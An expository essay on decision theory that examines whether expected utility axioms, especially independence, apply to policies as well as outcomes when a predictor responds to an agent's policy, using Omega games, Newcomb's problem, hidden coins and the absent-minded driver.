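# Outcome Utilities, Policy Utilities and Rationality Axioms When an Agent Faces a Predictor

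## Outcomes, policies and the axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and ranks the options by the weighted sum. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation. They proved that any agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

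The gambles in that theorem have outcomes as their prizes. An agent also has preferences about its own conduct, such as which plan to follow or whether to decide by tossing a coin. In most situations these preferences satisfy the axioms whenever the agent's preferences over outcomes do. But when somebody else forecasts the agent's conduct and acts on the forecast, the agent can satisfy every axiom over outcomes and still violate one over its own plans. The usual argument that such a violation costs the agent money may then fail. Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on whether the axioms should apply to plans as well as outcomes.

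### Outcomes, lotteries, actions and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. An *outcome* is a complete description of whatever the agent cares about for its own sake. The walker cares about staying dry and having her hands free, so there are three outcomes: dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, and wet. An *action* is something she can do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. Her preferences among outcomes are non-instrumental. Her preferences among actions are instrumental, because she cares about carrying an umbrella only for what results from it.

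A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the chance of rain is 60 percent, leaving the umbrella leads to a lottery with a 0.6 chance of "wet" and a 0.4 chance of "dry and unencumbered". Taking it leads to "dry but carrying an umbrella" for certain, which is a lottery with only one possible outcome. Suppose the *outcome utilities* are 10 for dry and unencumbered, 5 for dry with the umbrella and 0 for wet. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has an expected utility of 5, so she should take it.

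These numbers represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The encyclopedia entry replaces them with 8, 4 and 2, which rank the outcomes in the same way, but now leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the recommendation reverses. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each never changes the recommendation, but stretching some gaps and shrinking others can.

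A *policy* fully specifies what the agent will do, including what it will do after each possible observation. Suppose the walker can check a forecast that is right nine times in ten, whether or not rain is on the way. Her four policies are to always take the umbrella, always leave it, follow the forecast, or do the opposite. If she follows the forecast, she ends up dry with the umbrella 58 percent of the time, dry without it 36 percent of the time, and wet 6 percent of the time. The *policy value* is the expected outcome utility of adopting the policy, which here is 0.58 × 5 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.06 × 0 = 6.5.

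Finally, a *mixed policy* selects among actions with stated probabilities. The walker might ignore the forecast and toss a fair coin, taking the umbrella on heads. This is worth 4.5, halfway between the 5 for taking it and the 4 for leaving it. The value is halfway because the weather does not depend on how the walker decides, so mixing two policies has the same effect as mixing the two lotteries they lead to.

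### The four axioms and the theorem

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of the axioms as requirements of rationality, takes preferences over lotteries as its subject (it calls them "prospects") and lists four conditions that together entail expected utility theory for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. In plain terms they are:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
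- **Transitivity.** An agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some mixture of A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers A mixed with C to B mixed with C in the same proportion, for every C.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a condition called Reduction, under which an agent is indifferent between one-stage and multi-stage lotteries that have the same final probabilities. Anyone who defines a lottery as a probability distribution has already assumed this, because a coin toss followed by a die roll is then the same lottery as a single draw with the same overall chances.

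The disputed axiom is independence. The argument for it supposes that an agent prefers A to B and must pick one of them, and that a coin decides whether it receives its pick or C. If it receives C, the pick made no difference. If it receives its pick, it is better off having picked A. So it should pick A. This argument assumes that picking A rather than B doesn't affect the coin or anything else.

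If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of u. The function is unique up to the rescaling described above. Conversely, any agent that maximizes the expected value of such a function satisfies the axioms.

Two lines of algebra show what independence contributes. Let b and w be the best and the worst outcome at stake. For any lottery X, let u(X) be the probability at which the agent is indifferent between X and a gamble that yields b with that probability and w otherwise. Continuity guarantees that there is such a probability. Independence (in a form for indifference, which follows from the axioms together) allows one to swap A and B for their equivalent gambles inside a mixture. Writing ~ for indifference:

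pA + (1 − p)B ~ p[u(A)b + (1 − u(A))w] + (1 − p)[u(B)b + (1 − u(B))w]

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

The second line only groups together the chances of getting b on the right-hand side of the first. This makes value *linear in probabilities*. Plotted against p, the value of the mixture is a straight line from u(B) to u(A). A mixture is therefore never worth more than the better of its two lotteries or less than the worse. Such an agent may toss a coin between two lotteries it likes equally, but it never has a positive reason to.

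### The Allais choices

People do not always choose this way. The French economist Maurice Allais found the classic counterexample in 1952 and published it in 1953, which, as Mongin (2018) notes, was not long after von Neumann and Morgenstern had first put expected utility on an axiomatic footing. A version with convenient numbers asks for two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
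| Choice 2 | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people pick 1A and 2B. In choice 1, a certain large sum seems better than a slightly larger sum with a small risk. In choice 2, both options are unlikely to pay out and the difference between 33 and 34 percent looks negligible, so people choose the bigger prize.

The trouble is that choice 2 is just choice 1 scaled down. A 34 percent chance of playing 1B gives $27,000 with probability 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33, which is 2B, and a 34 percent chance of 1A is 2A. So the second pair consists of the first pair mixed with "nothing" in the same proportion, and under independence the preference should carry over. The algebra leaves no way out through a clever choice of u. Let u($0) be zero, which the freedom to add a constant allows. A preference for 1A then means that

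u($24,000) > (33/34)·u($27,000).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34·u($24,000) > 0.33·u($27,000),

which is a preference for 2A. Nothing here depends on how much the person values an extra dollar, so it does not help to point out that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it.

Schwarz presents the same pattern with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, where the role of C is easier to see. One lottery pays £1,000 on green or blue. The other pays £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Many people choose the second lottery when red pays nothing in both, but choose the first, which then guarantees £1,000, when red pays £1,000 in both. The two cases differ only in the payoff for red, which is always the same for both lotteries.

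Schwarz does not regard such choosers as simply confused. Someone who draws the blue ball after turning down a sure £1,000 may feel considerable frustration, and if she cares about that, "£0" does not fully describe her outcome. The algebra shows that these choices conflict with expected utility only for someone who cares about nothing but the money.

### Money pumps

The usual argument that violating an axiom is irrational is that it exposes an agent to a *money pump*, a foreseeable series of offers that leads the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a simple example in which a job candidate's preferences violate transitivity. He holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A), and the alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers C to A because it pays more,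 but he prefers B to C and A to B because the titles are better. The dean charges $20 a swap. After trading A for C, C for B and B for A, the candidate has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

The pump for the Allais preferences works as follows. At noon somebody will roll a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch determines the prize. Setting A gives the agent $24,000, and setting B gives it a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before noon the agent faces choice 2, prefers B, and pays a penny to move the switch. Suppose the die then shows 12. The agent now faces choice 1, prefers A, and pays another penny to move the switch back. It has lost two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the die had shown 80, the agent would have lost one cent on a switch that didn't affect the outcome.

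As it stands, this pump works only on an agent that treats each offer as the last. An agent that knows the timetable can foresee that it will pay to restore setting A at 12:05. Spending a penny before noon would therefore gain it nothing, so it will leave the switch alone. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simplest pumps, since a money pump proves little unless the victim knew the whole set-up in advance. His remedy, in the case of the professorships, is to ask for the money first. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for a small fee and end the matter there. If the candidate declines, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if he declines that too, C in exchange for A. The candidate can foresee that he would take C at the last stage. At the middle stage he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the start he is choosing between B and A minus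 the fee, and he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. He also has to answer the objection that an agent could choose a plan at the outset and stick to it. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

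### Newcomb's problem

In all of these examples, the agent's circumstances do not depend on how it decides. In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle in which they do. In Schwarz's version, a transparent box contains £1,000 and a blue box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the blue box alone or take both. Last night a demon scanned your brain and predicted what you would do, and such predictions have almost always been right. The demon put the million in the blue box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

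| | Million in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

The demon is a *predictor*, an agent or process whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the decision-maker's policy. Many discussions name it Omega.

People who would take both boxes argue that the contents are already in place, and that in either column taking both yields £1,000 more. Those who would take one box cite the record, in which nearly everyone who took one box left with £1 million and most who took both left with £1,000. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

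It is easier to calculate the value of each policy than to settle the dispute about what to do in front of the boxes. Let q be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever policy the agent has, and let utility be proportional to money. The policy of taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q, and the policy of taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q). At Schwarz's figure of 95 percent accuracy, these values are £950,000 and £51,000. One-boxing has the higher value for any q above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. The walker could calculate her chance of getting wet if she left her umbrella at home without asking how anyone expected her to behave, but here the lottery that a policy leads to depends on the prediction of that policy.

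### Do the axioms apply to policies?

The question about policies arose in an online discussion of the Allais choices and the penny pump. One participant described a small game against a predictor. The player has ordinary utilities over the payoffs, but the player's preferences between moves violate independence, and the usual pump extracts nothing. The participant then considered a natural explanation, that outcomes have utility while policies have only expected utility, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms need not hold for policies.

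This is a correct account of the theorem, whose lotteries have outcomes as prizes. A mixed policy instead assigns probabilities to actions. The two look similar, and the difference doesn't matter for the walker with her coin, because a half-and-half mixture of actions produces a half-and-half mixture of the lotteries they lead to. But a predictor can forecast the mixture itself and respond to it as a whole, and then the axioms don't guarantee that the mixture's utility is the average of the actions' utilities.

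The same participant saw a problem with this argument. Money is also a means to an end, and getting it is one more policy in the competition for scarce resources. If being a means to something else were enough to exempt a thing from the axioms, the dollars in the Allais choices and the pennies in the money pump would be exempt too. An observer who sees only which sums and plans a person prefers, without knowing what game the person is playing, might then be unable to tell an irrational preference from a sensible response to a predictor.

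## How a predictor makes the value of a policy nonlinear

The game from the online discussion has two players, an agent and Omega. The agent plays a or b, Omega plays c or d, and the table gives the agent's utility for each combination. The game is zero-sum, so Omega gains exactly what the agent loses.

| | Omega plays c | Omega plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 0 | 4 |
| Agent plays b | 4 | 1 |

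Omega knows the agent's policy before choosing its own move, perhaps because it has read the agent's source code or has played against the agent many times. If the agent's policy is always to play a, Omega plays c and the agent gets 0. If the policy is always to play b, Omega plays d and the agent gets 1. So always playing b is the better of these two policies.

The agent now has a *hidden coin*, a randomizing device whose result Omega cannot learn before it responds. The agent plays a on heads and b on tails. Omega knows this plan but must choose the same move for both results. Playing c would give the agent 0 on heads and 4 on tails, an average of 2. Playing d would give it 4 on heads and 1 on tails, an average of 2.5. Omega therefore plays c, so the mixed policy is worth 2, which is more than a or b is worth alone. But an agent that obeys the axioms never values a mixture of two lotteries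 above the better one.

### The value function

Let p be the probability that the policy selects a. If Omega plays c, the agent's expected utility is 0·p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 4p. If Omega plays d, it is 4p + 1·(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Omega chooses whichever is lower, so the policy value is

V(p) = min(4 − 4p, 1 + 3p).

Each expression inside the brackets is a straight line in p, but the minimum of the two bends where the lines cross. The value rises from 1 at p = 0 to the crossing point, then falls to 0 at p = 1. The lines cross where 4 − 4p = 1 + 3p, so the agent does best at p = 3/7, where the value is 16/7, or about 2.29. Omega plays d if p is below 3/7 and c if p is above it. At exactly 3/7, both moves give the agent the same expected utility.

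An Omega with no ability to predict could also hold the agent to 16/7 by playing c with probability 3/7, which would make a and b each worth 16/7 to the agent. So Omega's foresight helps it only against agents that lack a hidden coin or use the wrong odds.

### The step at which independence fails

The agent prefers b to a, so independence requires it to prefer an even mixture of b with itself to an even mixture of a and b. The first mixture is just b, which is worth 1, and the second is worth 2, so the agent prefers the second and violates independence.

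The usual argument for independence assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect its payoff if the coin gives it C instead. Let C be b, so the agent plays b on tails and chooses only what to play on heads. If it chooses b for heads, Omega predicts b with certainty and plays d, so the agent gets 1 on tails. If it chooses a for heads, Omega plays c, so the agent gets 4 on tails. The agent plays b on tails in both cases, but its choice for heads changes the payoff from b. By choosing a instead of b for heads, the agent loses 1 on heads and gains 3 on tails, for an average gain of 1 over the coin flip.

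The same step is visible in the algebra. Write u(a, c) for the agent's utility when it plays a and Omega plays c. Then

½V(a) + ½V(b) = ½u(a, c) + ½u(b, d) = 0.5

V(½a + ½b) = ½u(a, c) + ½u(b, c) = 2.

The first line pairs each action with Omega's best reply to that action. In the second, Omega must use one reply against both. Expected utility is linear in p for a fixed reply, but V becomes nonlinear because the reply changes with p. With a hostile predictor, this change can only favour mixing, since a single reply can't hurt the agent more than a separate reply to each action would. The graph of V therefore lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints.

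The other three axioms hold over the policies in this game. Each policy's value is a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. The value has no jumps, so continuity holds. Part of independence also holds, because adding a fixed payoff that nobody can influence gives Omega no reason to change its reply. Suppose a coin decides whether the game takes place, and the agent gets 2 if it does not. The policy of playing a is then worth 1 and the policy of playing b is worth 1.5, so b still ranks higher.

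Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo² Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, built an axiom system around this weaker condition, which they call certainty-independence. The expected utility axioms do not imply von Neumann and Morgenstern's recommendation to play a zero-sum game so as to secure the highest guaranteed expected utility. To justify it, Hart and colleagues require a preference to hold after mixing with C only when C gives the same lottery whatever anyone does. Another axiom is that replacing two of the opponent's moves with their average never hurts the player, because the opponent loses some control, and replacing two of the player's own moves with their average never helps.

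They prove from these and some standard conditions that the player ranks lotteries by expected utility and games by their guaranteed value. Playing a fixed policy against Omega amounts to a game in which the agent has only one move, and the value of that game in their system is V(p). So a consistent set of axioms can impose full independence on lotteries while allowing the agent to prefer the hidden coin. The theorem does not prove that every rational agent must evaluate games this way, since the axiom about control already assumes a very capable opponent.

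b also therefore has no value of its own in this game, since it yields 1 as a policy by itself and 4 as half of an even mixture. This is a problem for learning programs that estimate each action's value and then choose the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such programs in settings where rewards may depend directly on the policy. The programs may fail to converge on the best policy, according to the summary in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

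### The lotteries behind the policies

None of this conflicts with the axioms over outcomes. The policies of playing a and playing b lead with certainty to 0 and 1, respectively. An even mixture of those two lotteries gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth 0.5. The agent can obtain this mixture with a *shown coin*, one whose result Omega learns before it responds. Omega then plays c after heads and d after tails.

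| Policy | Omega's move | Resulting lottery | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | c | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Always b | d | 1 for certain | 1 |
| Even mix, shown coin | c after heads, d after tails | half 0, half 1 | 0.5 |
| Even mix, hidden coin | c | half 0, half 4 | 2 |

Independence over outcomes constrains how the agent values the lottery in the third row, and the agent values it exactly as the axiom requires. The hidden coin produces a different lottery, with a 4 where the shown coin has a 1. The agent prefers it because 4 is better than 1. It has no taste for coin tosses as such. (Whether someone could exploit this preference by offering trades during the game depends on what Omega can foresee about the trades.)

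*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for programs that other parties can analyse before dealing with them. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to simulate the robot first. In "mixed-strategy simulation", she learns only the probabilities with which the robot will act, so Bob's coin is hidden. In "pure-strategy simulation", she learns the action itself, so the coin is shown. The paper's definitions of Bob's expected utility in the two cases differ only in where the average is taken. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice finds her best reply to each possible action, and the average is taken over the results. With mixed-strategy simulation, she finds one best reply to the whole set of probabilities. Bob's expected utility is always linear in those probabilities under pure-strategy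 simulation, but not always under mixed-strategy simulation.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob sends a robot that uses a random number generator to choose each move with probability one third. A simulation that reveals only these probabilities doesn't help Alice, but one that reveals the robot's actual move lets her win every time. Suppose instead that Bob picks at random from three robots, each of which can make only one move. Either kind of simulation now reveals the move. Each move still has probability one third, but Bob randomizes before Alice simulates the robot, so she sees the result. A coin that an agent tosses to choose a policy is likewise a shown coin if the predictor reads the policy afterwards.

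The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which you can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city you will be in and is waiting there. For a small fee, you can choose by tossing a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. This cuts your risk of dying from about 1 to 1/2. If Death could predict the toss, paying the fee would not reduce the risk.

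### Helpful and self-interested predictors

Now change only Omega's motive. The payoffs to the agent stay the same and Omega still cannot see the hidden coin, but it wants the agent to do well. It chooses the higher of the two expected utilities, and the policy value becomes

W(p) = max(4 − 4p, 1 + 3p).

| Probability of a | If Omega plays c | If Omega plays d | Hostile Omega | Helpful Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
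| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3/7 | 16/7 | 16/7 | 16/7 | 16/7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Now that Omega is helpful, always playing a and always playing b are both worth 4, because Omega matches its move to the agent's. Any mixture is worse, since Omega doesn't know which action to match, and the worst odds are the ones that were best against a hostile Omega. If Omega sees how the coin lands, it can match its move to the result, so the policy is worth 4 at any odds.

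Independence fails in the opposite direction. The agent prefers always playing b, worth 4, to playing a with probability 3/4, worth 3.25. Mixing each policy evenly with always playing a reverses this preference. The first policy becomes an even mixture of a and b, worth 2.5, and the second comes to play a with probability 7/8, worth 3.625. The agent's outcome utilities are the same in both games, so whether it likes or dislikes randomizing depends entirely on Omega's motive. An observer who saw only the agent's attitude to randomizing would therefore learn about its situation as well as its tastes.

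Many predictors pursue their own interests rather than trying to help or harm the agent. In another game from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000. If the robot defects, it steals the $100,000. If she walks away, nobody gains or loses. If Alice has simulated the robot and knows it will cooperate with probability x, lending is worth 20x − 100(1 − x) thousand dollars to her. This is at least zero when x is at least 5/6, so she lends in that case (ties go in Bob's favour) and walks away otherwise.

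If Alice lends, Bob's expected gain is 20x + 100(1 − x), or 100 − 80x. His value function is therefore 0 below x = 5/6, jumps to about 33 at that point, and falls to 20 at x = 1. If Alice could see the coin, she would lend only when the robot was about to cooperate, and Bob's expected gain would be 20x. Hiding the coin is better for Bob at x = 5/6, where he gets about 33 instead of 17, but showing it is better at x = 1/2, where he gets 10 instead of 0.

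The hidden coin can also harm Bob when Alice has to decide whether to pay for the simulation. Bob always has a reason to lower his robot's cooperation rate to 5/6. At that rate, Alice expects to gain nothing from lending, so she can't recover the fee. Kovařík and colleagues show that the only equilibrium is then for her to walk away. If simulation instead reveals the robot's actual move, the game has an equilibrium in which both do better.

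### Newcomb's problem with a coin

A predictor that responds to conduct does not always make policy value nonlinear. Let r be the probability that a policy takes only the blue box in Newcomb's problem. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, write out the expected payoff under two assumptions. On the first, the probability of each prediction given each action is fixed. If the predictor is right 95 percent of the time, the policy is worth

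950,000r + 51,000(1 − r)

pounds. On the second assumption, the probability that the blue box is full is some number g that does not depend on the action. The policy is then worth

1,000,000g + 1,000(1 − r).

The two formulas recommend opposite actions, but both are linear in r. The first assumes that the predictor forecasts an action equally well when a coin determines it, as if the predictor had been shown the result of the coin. The second assumes that the contents of the box do not depend on the agent's choice. Independence over policies holds under either assumption.

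Neither formula covers a player who decides by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. A reader of a decision theory FAQ that crazy88 (2013) helped to write asked what happens in this case, and another commenter suggested two ways of completing the problem. The predictor could leave the blue box empty whenever it expects the player to use a coin, or it could fill the box in proportion, so that a player who uses a fair coin finds half the money in it.

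Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem into print in 1969, had taken the first course in a footnote. In his version, the predictor leaves the blue box empty if it predicts that you will consciously randomize, for example by tossing a coin or by letting the colour of the next object you see decide. Suppose the predictor is always right about your policy. Always taking one box is then worth £1,000,000, and always taking both is worth £1,000. If you take one box with a probability r strictly between 0 and 1, the blue box is empty and you get £1,000 only if you take both boxes. That policy is worth £1,000(1 − r), which is a tenth of a penny when r is 0.999999.

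Independence fails. You prefer taking one box to taking both, but if you mix each option evenly with taking both, your preference reverses, because the first becomes a coin toss worth £500 while the second is still worth £1,000.

Continuity fails too. Let A be taking one box (£1,000,000), B taking both (£1,000) and C tossing a fair coin (£500). Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any such mixture takes one box with a probability between 1/2 and 1, so it is worth less than £500, well short of B's £1,000. The jump in Bob's value function breaks continuity in the same way. A robot that cooperates with probability 5/6 is worth more to him than one that always cooperates, and one that always defects is worth nothing. Any mixture of the 5/6 robot and the one that always defects is also worth nothing, because it cooperates too rarely for Alice to lend.

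Continuity fails only because the predictor reacts differently to certainty and to odds of a million to one. If the predictor became gradually more likely to leave the box empty as r moved away from 1, the value would fall steeply but without a jump. Continuity would then hold, but independence would still fail.

Filling the box in proportion to r removes both failures. The box then contains 1,000,000r pounds whichever action the coin selects, and the player adds £1,000 with probability 1 − r. The policy is worth 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r) pounds, which is linear in r. A fair coin is worth £500,500, the same as an even mixture of the two pure policies' lotteries. The player's utilities for money and the values of the two pure policies are the same in both versions, but the axioms hold over policies only in this one.

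### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a problem in which the value of a policy is nonlinear even though there is no predictor. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), and the second leads home (utility 4). If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel (utility 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another, so he must use the same plan at both.

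If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Now let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection, with a fresh toss each time. He reaches home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². The policy value is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This curve is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25, which is also better than always continuing. Independence fails as it did against Omega, because the driver prefers continuing to exiting but prefers an even mixture of exiting and continuing to continuing mixed with itself.

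The timing of the toss matters here too. If the driver tosses a coin once in the bar and does the same thing at both intersections, his expected payoff is 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, and he can never reach home. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and show that randomizing once at the outset never beats the best pure policy, because it only mixes the lotteries that pure policies lead to. Randomizing at each intersection can help because the two tosses may come out differently.

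If the driver could tell the intersections apart, and continued with probability p₁ at the first and p₂ at the second, the value would be p₁(4 − 3p₂), which is linear in each probability when the other is fixed. He would set p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 and drive home. Because he can't tell them apart, p₁ and p₂ must be equal, and the product p₁p₂ becomes a square, which makes the value a curve. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this kind of nonlinearity can arise only when a person may face the same decision twice on one path without knowing it. Otherwise the value is linear in the probabilities used at each decision, and the person can always do at least as well by choosing the best action with certainty.

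A predictor can replace the first intersection. Suppose it runs a copy of the driver's policy once, and the copy tosses its own coin. If the copy exits, the predictor sends the driver to the disastrous area. If the copy continues, the predictor brings him to the second exit and lets him choose. The value of the policy is again 4p − 3p². In both cases, the same p sets the driver's chance of reaching the second exit and his chance of taking it. In Leonard Savage's version of standard expected utility theory, states of the world do not depend on the agent's act. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because it depends on what the driver did at the first.

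A policy's value can stay linear even when the policy is consulted twice. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs one copy of the player, with its own coin, and fills the blue box if the copy takes one box. The box is then full with probability r, and the value is 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r), as in the proportional version. This is linear because the copy's action and the player's action each add their own amount to the total. The driver's value has a squared term because the value of exiting at the second intersection depends on having continued at the first.

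Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in what happens once the driver is on the road. Suppose he has planned always to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth half of 0 plus half of 4, or 2. That is more than the 1 he expects from his plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't foresee in the bar. Randomizing does not remove the conflict. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, then at an intersection he should assign probability 3/5 to its being the first. If he then recalculates, assuming that any change applies at both intersections, he will want to continue with probability only 1/3.

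The result is different if he holds his behaviour at the other intersection fixed at the planned odds. Exiting is then worth 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first intersection and 1 if he is at the second, which also averages 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply to Piccione and Rubinstein that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein see some appeal in both ways of reasoning at the intersection and think neither is valid in every case.

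## What causal, evidential and policy-level theories hold fixed

An agent facing Omega, like the absent-minded driver at an intersection, gets different answers depending on what it holds fixed. To work out which lottery a policy leads to, the agent needs the payoff table and a view on whether Omega would have responded differently to a different policy. V(p) is calculated on the assumption that Omega would have. Many philosophers think this is the wrong assumption for someone deciding what to do.

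Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a formula that covers most of the competing theories. If u(O) is the utility of an outcome O, the value of an option A is

U(A) = Σ P_A(O)·u(O),

where P_A(O) is the probability of O on the supposition that the agent does A. Every such theory takes an ordinary expectation of outcome utility, so none of them breaks the axioms over outcomes. They disagree about P_A.

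Causal and evidential decision theory disagree because there are two ways to suppose something. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of supposing that Nazi Germany built nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened, Hitler would probably have used them. If we instead add the supposition to what we already believe, we keep our knowledge that he used none and infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Causal decision theory supposes acts in the first way and evidential decision theory in the second. A causal theorist who imagines switching from a to b holds fixed everything the switch wouldn't affect, including a forecast Omega has already made. An evidential theorist treats the switch as evidence and infers from it what Omega must have forecast.

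### Three valuations of one game

Let q be the agent's credence that Omega plays c. A causal theorist holds q fixed while comparing policies. Playing a is then worth 4 − 4q, playing b is worth 1 + 3q, and a policy that selects a with probability p is worth

p(4 − 4q) + (1 − p)(1 + 3q).

This is a straight line in p with slope 3 − 7q. The agent prefers a if q is below 3/7 and b if q is above it. If q is exactly 3/7, the agent is indifferent between all policies. Independence therefore holds over policies, and the agent never has a reason to toss the hidden coin.

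An evidential theorist includes each mixed policy among the options and conditions on having adopted it. If the agent is sure that Omega reads its policy correctly and replies to the agent's disadvantage, the result is the curved function V(p). *Functional decision theory*, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* proposes as a successor to causal and evidential decision theory, gives the same function, but here the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure produced a certain policy. A predictor that has read the agent's source code is working from the same procedure, so its forecast would change with the policy. An evidential theorist lets the forecast vary with the policy wherever the two are correlated, whereas a functional theorist does so only where the forecast depends on the procedure. An updateless agent chooses the policy judged best before any observation. The agent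 learns nothing before it moves in this game, so that is also the policy with the highest V(p). The theories can disagree when an observation comes first, as in counterfactual mugging.

| Policy | Causal, q = 1/2 | Causal, q = 3/7 | Evidential, functional, updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | 16/7 | 0 |
| Even mix | 2.25 | 16/7 | 2 |
| a with probability 3/7 | 16/7 | 16/7 | 16/7 |
| Always b | 2.5 | 16/7 | 1 |

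The causal value also equals q(4 − 4p) + (1 − q)(1 + 3p), an average of the two lines that make up V, with fixed weights. Since V(p) is the lower of the two lines at each p, the causal value is never below V(p). The lines cross at p = 3/7, so the two values are equal there for every q.

### When the agent's credence follows its inclination

A causal reasoner who trusts Omega's forecasts can't choose q freely. If it notices that it is leaning towards a, it has evidence that Omega has forecast a and will play c. Suppose that, while it is undecided, its credence in c equals its probability of ending up with a. When that probability is 0.6, a looks worth 1.6 and b looks worth 2.8, so it leans towards b. At 0.2, a looks worth 3.2 and b only 1.6, so it leans towards a. It settles only when the probability is 3/7, where a and b look equally good.

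The pure policies lack what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called ratifiability. An act is *ratifiable* if no alternative has a higher expected utility on the assumption that the agent has chosen that act. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) formalizes this using U(B|A), the causal value of B calculated with the credences the agent would have on learning that it will do A. A is ratifiable if U(A|A) is at least as great as U(B|A) for every alternative B.

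Neither pure policy is ratifiable in this payoff table, because the other act always pays more in the column the agent expects. An agent that settles on a expects c, where a pays 0 and b pays 4. An agent that settles on b expects d, where b pays 1 and a pays 4. Skyrms notes that U(A|A) is the evidential value of A. The evidential theorist compares 0 for a with 1 for b, which are in different columns, while the causal theorist compares payoffs within a column. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sees a threat to the whole debate between them, because an agent's credences about what its act would bring about collapse into the evidential ones once it updates on having done the act.

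The mixed policy with p = 3/7 is ratifiable if adopting it leaves the agent with a credence of 3/7 in c, since every alternative is then also worth 16/7. Whether it does depends on how Omega breaks its tie. If Omega always played c against that policy, b would be worth 4 and the policy would not be ratifiable, although its policy value would still be 16/7.

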